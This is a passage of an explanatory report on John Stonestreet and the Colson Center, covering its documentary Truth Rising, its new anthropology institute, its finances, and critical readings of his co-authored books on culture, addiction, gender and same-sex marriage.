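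*Truth Rising* has reached far more people. The Center made the documentary with Focus on the Family and released it online on 5 September 2025. It runs for just over two hours and features the veteran Christian author Os Guinness. Reformed Perspective's review, which gave the film eight out of ten, summarises its argument that civilisations have turning points and that the West has reached one. According to The Gazette, the Colorado Springs newspaper, the film holds that Christians can stop the West's decline.

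Baptist News Global criticised *Truth Rising* for its associations. It reported that Focus on the Family had promoted the film in London at a meeting of the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, which it said "seeks to dismantle the European Commission and the European Court of Justice". This is guilt by association, since showing a film at a conference does not commit its makers to everything the organisers want. However, according to the film's promotional website, Focus on the Family and the Colson Center "share the same commitment" as the gathering to address the problems of Western civilisation, so it is fair to ask how far that shared commitment extends.

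A film about decline also carries a risk that Stonestreet himself has described. In a speech to the Wilberforce Weekend in April 2016, he said that Christians who let the present moment shape them fall into despair, outrage or fear. A pastor who had fought same-sex marriage in his state had told him, "John, it's over. We've lost." Stonestreet answered this attitude with the Catholic writer Richard John Neuhaus's line that despair is a sin because Christ has risen. He also said that he and his colleagues told one another "Outrage is not a cultural strategy" whenever they planned Breakpoint. But he admitted that his own Facebook post two days earlier, about a Colorado school that taught four-year-olds about transgender topics, had drawn "an awful lot of outrage" in the comments.

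*Truth Rising* tried to address this problem with a free four-part study for small groups, meant to take people from feeling powerless to knowing what God has called them to do. The Center reported that about 672,000 people had watched the film by the end of 2025, although the same report elsewhere calls this the number of views. Just over 17,000 people had registered for the study. Even if each of them led a group of ten, most of the audience would have heard the film's warning without taking the study on how to respond.

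### The Institute for Christian Anthropology

The Center's newest project, the Institute for Christian Anthropology, dates from 2026. Its purpose is to address confusion about what it means to be human, which makes it the project closest to Stonestreet's own interests. "Anthropology" here means the Christian doctrine of human nature, not the study of human societies.

Its executive director, Jennifer Patterson, has a doctorate in moral theology from the Catholic University of America and, according to the Colson Center's *Jennifer Patterson, Ph.D*, more than three decades of experience in public policy. She is also a senior fellow at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington. In an interview for the impact report, she said that her policy work taught her how much depends on one's view of human nature. People who treat poverty as purely material,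 for instance, overlook the breakdown of relationships that often comes with it.

The institute plans to bring scholars together and turn their work into research, courses, media and events for churches, schools and other institutions. It will focus on the body, technology (including AI) and the loss of meaning, especially among young people. It builds on the Identity Project, a video library for parents, pastors and teachers that the Center offers with Alliance Defending Freedom.

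Patterson calls it "heartbreaking" to hear from people who changed their gender and regretted it, and treats their regret as a sign of what happens when a culture denies human nature. Their accounts deserve a hearing, but they can't show how common regret is, or how people fare who wanted to transition but didn't. An institute that employs scholars can study these questions better than a daily commentary can. Its value will depend partly on whether it publishes findings its supporters dislike, and it is too new for anyone to know whether it will.

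### Finances

The Center's revenue has more than tripled since its first year. The figures below come from its tax filings for years ending in June, as Siviq reports them.

| Year to June | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.29m | $1.48m | +$0.81m |
| 2019 | $3.60m | $3.80m | −$0.19m |
| 2021 | $5.46m | $4.59m | +$0.88m |
| 2022 | $6.87m | $5.92m | +$0.94m |
| 2023 | $6.79m | $6.96m | −$0.17m |
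| 2024 | $7.27m | $8.04m | −$0.77m |
| 2025 | $7.77m | $7.41m | +$0.36m |

The Center's revenue rose by 42 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but consumer prices rose by about a fifth, so real growth was less than half that. The Center spent more than it received in 2023 and 2024. It returned to surplus in 2025, partly by cutting expenses by more than $600,000.

Donations supplied $5.65 million of the 2025 total. Most of the rest, $1.96 million, came from programme fees and similar income. Cause IQ's *The Colson Center for Christian Worldview* gives programme income of $1.44 million for 2023, so programme income rose by 36 per cent in two years, while donations rose by 7 per cent. The largest grant that Cause IQ lists, $1.32 million, came through the National Christian Foundation, which passes on money from individual donors, so the listing does not show who gave the money.

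MinistryWatch, an independent group that rates Christian charities, used 2021 figures for its *Ministry Spotlight* profile of the Center. It gave the Center an A for transparency and 96 out of 100 for donor confidence, but only three stars out of five for financial efficiency. The Center was spending 10 per cent of its revenue on fundraising, twice the figure for similar ministries, and by 2025 the share had risen to 13 per cent. Stonestreet's pay and benefits came to $282,829 that year, more than the top officer receives at 86 per cent of similarly sized nonprofits in Siviq's comparison. The Center told the tax authorities that an independent specialist had supplied comparable salaries for his post.

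## The five co-authored books and their arguments

Stonestreet wrote all five of his books with other people. He wrote the first, the textbook *Making Sense of Your World*, with the two professors who created the worldview course at Bryan College. They had published a version without him in 1991. The other four books came out after he joined Colson's staff.

| Book | Co-authors | Publisher and year |
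|---|---|---|
| *Making Sense of Your World* | W. Gary Phillips and William E. Brown | Sheffield, 2008 (second edition) |
| *Same-Sex Marriage* | Sean McDowell | Baker Books, 2014 |
| *Restoring All Things* | Warren Cole Smith | Baker Books, 2015 |
| *A Practical Guide to Culture* | Brett Kunkle | David C Cook, 2017 |
| *A Student's Guide to Culture* | Brett Kunkle | David C Cook, 2020 |

The textbook's date is the least certain, since Baker Publishing Group's *Restoring All Things* lists it among Stonestreet's books without a year. The last book adapts the culture guide for teenagers. In *2025 Year in Review*, Stonestreet (2025) expected a new edition of the original guide in 2026, but a German bookseller's listing for *A Practical Guide to Culture* now gives 6 April 2027. The new edition will cover artificial intelligence, abortion and mental health, none of which has its own chapter in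 the student version.

The textbook belongs to Orr's tradition of comparing systems of belief. The later books mostly take the Christian system as settled and focus on what to do with it, which was Colson's question. In the student guide, the chapter on why to trust the Bible is five pages long and comes fifteen pages from the end of the main text, after eight chapters on issues such as pornography and racial tension. A teenager who doubts the Bible would do better to start with that chapter.

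Reviewers have liked the books. Challies's review *A Practical Guide to Culture* (2017) called the guide "excellent", and Salvo's review *A Loving Proposal* used the same word for the marriage book. But these reviewers were fellow Christians who shared the authors' concerns, and some endorsers had worked with Stonestreet. Metaxas and McDowell both recommended *Restoring All Things*. Metaxas was Stonestreet's co-host at the time, and McDowell had written a book with him the year before. Reviews by people who disagree with the books are hard to find.

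### The story in four chapters

Stonestreet and Kunkle set out the story behind the later books in *A Practical Guide to Culture*. In creation, God makes human beings in his image and tells them to fill the earth and subdue it, so making culture is part of their purpose. In the fall, they rebel and become both the cause and the victims of the world's trouble. The two writers conclude that human effort cannot fix the world, and they count communism, eugenics and "sexual autonomy" among the failed attempts. In redemption, Christ dies for sin and defeats death. In restoration, God makes all things new and comes to live with his people.

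Many evangelicals know only the middle two chapters. In *Laying the Foundation for a Courageous Faith*, Craven traces this to the early twentieth-century quarrel between modernists and fundamentalists. He says the modernists kept the social benefits of Christianity but gave up the lordship of Christ, while the fundamentalists held on to Christ but were left with "a King without a Kingdom" because they came to treat redemption as a largely personal event.

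The missing chapters, creation and restoration, change what a Christian is supposed to do. If the story runs only from sin to forgiveness, a saved person has little to do in the world except tell other people. But if God made a good creation and will repair it, running a school or helping a former prisoner find work can be part of that repair. Stonestreet and Kunkle place the present between redemption and restoration, so they think Christians should first ask "What is our salvation for?" rather than "Have we lost?"

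They answer, drawing on Paul's second letter to the Corinthians, that "reconciled ones are to be reconcilers". A stricter evangelical could object, with some force, that Paul was writing about reconciling people to God, not about schools or prisons, and that in Revelation it is God who makes all things new. The command in Genesis and the duty to love one's neighbour are firmer grounds for social work. Stonestreet could appeal to both, though neither includes a promise that the work will last.

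### Ordinary people and the four questions

*Restoring All Things* is a collection of true stories about Christians who repair something near them. Smith, then vice president of the company that publishes WORLD magazine, and Stonestreet connect the stories to Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s. Tocqueville credited much of the country's strength to its churches, local politics and voluntary associations, which stand between the individual and the government. The two writers call this "the strength of the middle".

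One of their cases comes from Ferguson, Missouri, where a white police officer shot and killed Michael Brown, a black eighteen-year-old, in August 2014. Protests and some rioting followed. According to Salvo's *Redemption Afoot*, Pastor Roderick Burton and Michelle Higgins, both black residents of the town, risked their lives by going among the blocked highways to speak to people there. Higgins said they went to "communicate this profound theology that is the answer to all of their problems".

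The story fits the thesis well. Burton and Higgins held no public office, and they could speak to a grieving crowd in a way that the police could not. But Ferguson also had a problem that only a government, not a church, could solve. The US Justice Department reported in March 2015 that the city was using its police and court to raise money from fines, which fell most heavily on black residents.

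Stonestreet's own examples leave more room for government than Salvo's reviewer does in concluding that "government is not the solution. God is." In the April 2016 speech that The Washington Times (2016) published, his model for stopping evil was William Wilberforce, who fought the slave trade by getting Parliament to ban it. His example of something missing was the rule of law in poor countries. The state has to supply both the ban and the rule of law. The better version of the thesis is that churches and associations can do things that governments do badly, while governments still have much to do.

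Other chapters cover poverty, education, trafficking and abortion. Stonestreet told the radio host Kerby Anderson about the growth of pregnancy care centres and about restorative justice, which tries to return better people to society, not just keep bad ones off the streets. A few such stories can encourage a reader who thinks everything is lost, but they can't show how often this kind of work succeeds, because the authors chose them for their outcomes. Accounts of tutoring schemes that closed would also help a reader who wants to start one.

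Smith and Stonestreet give readers four questions for finding work of their own: what is good that Christians can "promote, protect, and celebrate", what is missing that they can contribute, what is evil that they can stop, and what is broken that they can restore. These match the four tasks the Colson Center now teaches, so the tasks go back at least to this 2015 book.

The wording has since changed from "stop" to "resist". Stonestreet still said "stop" in April 2016, although The Washington Times' conference supplement, *Promote Good • Resist Evil • Restore Brokenness* (2016), already had "resist" in its title. By 2024, in *A Message from the President* (Stonestreet, 2024), he had adopted "resist" too. The change is sensible, since people can resist an evil they have no power to stop. The supplement's title has only three tasks, probably because Stonestreet treated adding what is missing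 as part of championing the good.

It is less clear whether he and Smith invented the questions. Gabe Lyons, the founder of a Christian group called Q, offers a similar set in an undated Seedbed video: what is wrong, what is confused, what is right and what is missing. Three of the four nearly match theirs. Either side could have borrowed from the other, or both from someone else.

The questions are useful prompts for someone who has only ever asked what to oppose. But they don't help a person decide what is good and what is evil, which is what most of the disagreement is about. A Christian who supports same-sex marriage could list it among the good things to protect.

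### How culture shapes people

Stonestreet and Kunkle take their definition of culture from the writer Andy Crouch: "Culture is what human beings make of the world." It covers what people do freely, not by instinct, so eating is nature but garnishing the food is culture. What people make then has its own influence, shaping what the next person considers normal.

*Student's Guide to Culture* (Stonestreet and Kunkle, 2020), the version for teenagers, explains how an idea spreads. Someone has to champion it, usually an artist, celebrity or entrepreneur rather than the scholar who first thought of it. The champion puts the idea into an artifact, such as a song or podcast, and institutions keep it going. Stonestreet and Kunkle give the example of the Protestant Reformation, which they think would not have changed culture so deeply without the printing press.

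They also distinguish waves from undercurrents. Waves are the visible issues people argue about, such as gender identity or drugs, and undercurrents are the conditions and assumptions beneath them. The original guide has chapters on four undercurrents: the flood of information, the loss of a Christian sense of identity, loneliness among people who are always connected, and perpetual adolescence. The student version drops the last one.

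The two awards shows that Stonestreet likes to compare illustrate the difference. Miley Cyrus's performance was a wave. The Grammys wedding, with stained glass, a choir and the rapper Queen Latifah as minister, showed an undercurrent, because hardly anyone outside the Christian press thought it needed discussing. Yet in early 2014 same-sex marriage was still illegal in most states, and people were fighting over it in court. Evidently, an idea can be taken for granted on television while people elsewhere still dispute it. The lack of discussion is also hard to interpret, because some viewers approved while others may have disapproved but decided that a pop concert was not worth arguing about.

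Stonestreet makes a stronger claim about the sitcom *Will & Grace*, which he says did more to change minds about homosexuality than many political victories did on the other side. He may be right, but he offers no way to separate the show's influence from that of the many gay people who told their families and colleagues in the same years. Knowing a gay cousin probably has more influence than watching a gay character.

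The theory owes a good deal to sociology. Stonestreet says he learned from Os Guinness to ask why an idea seems plausible at one time and not another. Guinness wrote his doctorate on the sociologist Peter Berger. Berger and Thomas Luckmann argued in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966) that people create a social world and then experience it as simply given. Stonestreet's example is Darwin, who was not the first to propose common ancestry but won over the scientific establishment within decades. Stonestreet concludes that the culture must have been ready. It probably was, but Darwin also had far more evidence than his predecessors, and an account of success that leaves out the evidence can't distinguish well-supported ideas from fashionable ones.

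This background makes the chapter on gender surprising. There Stonestreet and Kunkle reject the claim that gender is "merely a social construction" by trying to show that it leads to absurd results. If a young person identifies as a sixty-five-year-old man, they ask, should the government send him a pension? But a social construct is made by a society, and one person can't change it by declaration. Money is a social construct, for example, and people can't become rich by identifying as rich. The pension age is also a social construct, since Congress chose it. Their argument does work against a different view, that a person's own declaration should always determine which sex the law treats them as.

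Part of gender has to count as culture under Stonestreet and Kunkle's own definition, because people freely decide what men and women should wear and which jobs suit them. Bodies are not culture, so Stonestreet and Kunkle could accept this and still hold that God made two sexes.

### Advice to parents on addiction

The chapters on gender, addiction and race each begin with "cultural lies" to reject. Those on gender and addiction then go back to the biblical story and end with action steps. The addiction chapter is the most practical application of this method.

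The first lie is that drug and alcohol abuse is not much of a problem, and the second is that it hurts only the user. Stonestreet and Kunkle answer the first with survey figures and the second with a list of harms to students, from assaults and injuries to failed courses. They argue that addiction comes from "an emptiness in the soul" rather than from what goes into the body. They consider alcohol one of God's good gifts if people drink with self-control, but they see recreational drugs as different because the whole purpose of taking them is to get high and give up control.

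The book advises parents to start by admitting that their own children are at risk and by showing self-control themselves. They should make family dinners routine and often have their children's friends at the house. Telling children to "just say no" is not enough, so parents should explain the reasons and use examples from real life. If a problem appears, they should confront it quickly and get professional help if needed. Finally, they should be wise about their own freedom to drink.

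Most of this is good advice, and a parent of any religion could follow it. It also suits Stonestreet's view that people learn by practice, since a child at the dinner table sees every evening how adults behave. Families who often eat together have fewer problems with drugs, but they may also have steadier jobs and happier marriages, so the shared meals may not explain all of the difference.

The diagnosis is much weaker than the advice. Many Americans became addicted to opioids after a doctor prescribed them for pain, and their souls were no emptier than those of other patients. Stonestreet and Kunkle themselves call the active ingredient of marijuana addictive, so the drug itself must be part of the cause. Their step about professional help is wiser than their theory, because a parent who took the theory literally might delay treatment while trying to fill the emptiness.

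### The figures about young people

The drug figures contain a mistake. Stonestreet and Kunkle write that, over twelve months, 35 per cent of twelfth graders used marijuana and "nearly 24%" used illicit drugs. The numbers match the 2015 results of Monitoring the Future, a long-running national survey that counts marijuana as an illicit drug, so the second figure can't be lower than the first over the same period. The second figure is almost certainly for the past month.

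They also report that 58 per cent of twelfth graders used alcohol, as evidence that abuse is common. The figure is accurate, but it includes students who had only one glass of wine at a wedding, and it was the lowest in the survey's history up to then. The figures for college students support them better, since marijuana use rose from 30 per cent in 2006 to 34 per cent in 2014.

The guide's most serious statistic is that 41 per cent of transgender people attempt suicide, against 1.6 per cent of the general population. Both numbers appear in the National Transgender Discrimination Survey, published in 2011. The survey asked adult volunteers, not a random sample, whether they had ever attempted suicide, so parents can't use the figure to estimate how many transgender teenagers will attempt it.

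Stonestreet and Kunkle present it as a consequence of believing "cultural lies". The survey researchers pointed to discrimination, having found higher rates among people who reported violence or bullying at school. The survey alone can't establish either explanation, because distress could come before or after the bullying. But the discrimination explanation at least has some support in the data, and the guide doesn't mention it.

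The two writers also compare gender dysphoria with anorexia, arguing that no doctor would tell a starving girl to trust her feelings and lose weight. But doctors refuse because losing more weight would harm her, so the comparison assumes without proof that medical transition is harmful too. Whether transition harms or helps a particular patient is a question for research, and for minors the evidence is weak enough that caution is reasonable.

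In the student guide, Stonestreet and Kunkle first mention studies that show "links" between smartphone use and anxiety and depression, then tell the reader in the next sentence that too much time on a phone "will impact your mental health". A link could also mean that unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Other researchers think that this average hides real harm to some children. Stonestreet and Kunkle's advice to think before buying a smartphone is sound in either case.

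### The dispute over same-sex marriage

McDowell and Stonestreet published *Same-Sex Marriage* in July 2014, according to Biola University (2015), where McDowell teaches. They expected same-sex marriage to become legal nationwide, and the Supreme Court legalized it eleven months later. They told the Baptist writer Trevin Wax (2014) that they had heard a youth pastor at a large church say the subject was no longer worth discussing. They thought the pastor was neglecting his duty, because Christians would still have to decide how to live and teach under the new law.

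McDowell and Stonestreet begin with a question from T.S. Eliot about what a machine is for, which one has to know before deciding what to do with it. When the Pharisees asked Jesus about divorce in Matthew 19, he went back to Genesis, where God makes male and female and the two become one flesh. McDowell and Stonestreet likewise start with Genesis rather than with the passages in Leviticus and Romans that condemn sex between men. They accept that the Bible never discusses same-sex marriage, but think Genesis shows what God meant marriage to be.

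McDowell and Stonestreet also make a case that relies on the philosophers Robert George, Sherif Girgis and Ryan Anderson rather than Scripture. On the "conjugal" view, marriage exists mainly to produce and protect the next generation, and the state recognises it but didn't invent it. On the "revisionist" view, people made marriage, and its purpose is to honour strong affection. McDowell and Stonestreet argue that adopting the revisionist view changes marriage for everybody. They add that even societies that accepted sex between men did not call those relationships marriages.

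The law has always let infertile and elderly couples marry, which is a problem for the conjugal view of marriage. Its defenders reply that a man and a woman still form the kind of union that can produce children, even if that particular couple can't. This is consistent, but it moves the purpose of marriage from children to the type of union, and someone who doesn't already hold the conjugal view has little reason to accept this reply. History also gives the view only partial support. Nearly all societies have joined men to women, but a great many have let one man marry several, which counts against "one man, one woman".

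The authors criticized their fellow evangelicals, telling Wax that they had held endless seminars on happy marriages without teaching what marriage is, and had never marched against no-fault divorce or cohabitation, which did more damage. They also said that Christians who claimed to "love the sinner, hate the sin" had done far more of the hating. They want Christians to stop "defending marriage" and rebuild it by example, as the early church did in the Roman Empire.

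Christianity Today places the book in a series of popular defences of the traditional view, which later included works by Kevin DeYoung and Preston Sprinkle. Christians who affirm same-sex marriage have answered the biblical argument. James Brownson, a New Testament scholar, argued in *Bible, Gender, Sexuality* (2013) that "one flesh" refers to a bond of kinship, not the physical fit of two bodies. Adam calls Eve "flesh of my flesh", and Laban uses a similar phrase to his nephew Jacob. On this reading, Genesis 2 stresses how alike the man and woman are, in contrast to the animals, and two people of the same sex can form the same lifelong bond.

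Matthew Vines added a practical argument in *God and the Gay Christian* (2014). He wrote that Christians have traditionally treated celibacy as a gift that some people have, but the traditional view now requires it of every gay Christian who can't marry someone of the other sex. He also cited God's statement that it was not good for the man to be alone. Vines thinks the biblical writers condemned lust and exploitation and had no concept of a faithful same-sex couple with a settled orientation.

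The best answer to Brownson is that before quoting the verse about "one flesh", Jesus reminded the Pharisees that the Creator "made them male and female", which he did not need to do if kinship was the whole point. Affirming readers reply that Jesus was answering a question about husbands who wanted to leave their wives, so he naturally described a husband and a wife.

McDowell and Stonestreet are right that the biblical writers knew marriage only as a union of men and women, and Brownson doesn't deny it. They disagree about whether Genesis makes the difference between the sexes a condition of marriage or only describes the usual case. Genesis does not say which, so defenders of the traditional view eventually need the passages in Leviticus and Romans that McDowell and Stonestreet chose not to start with.
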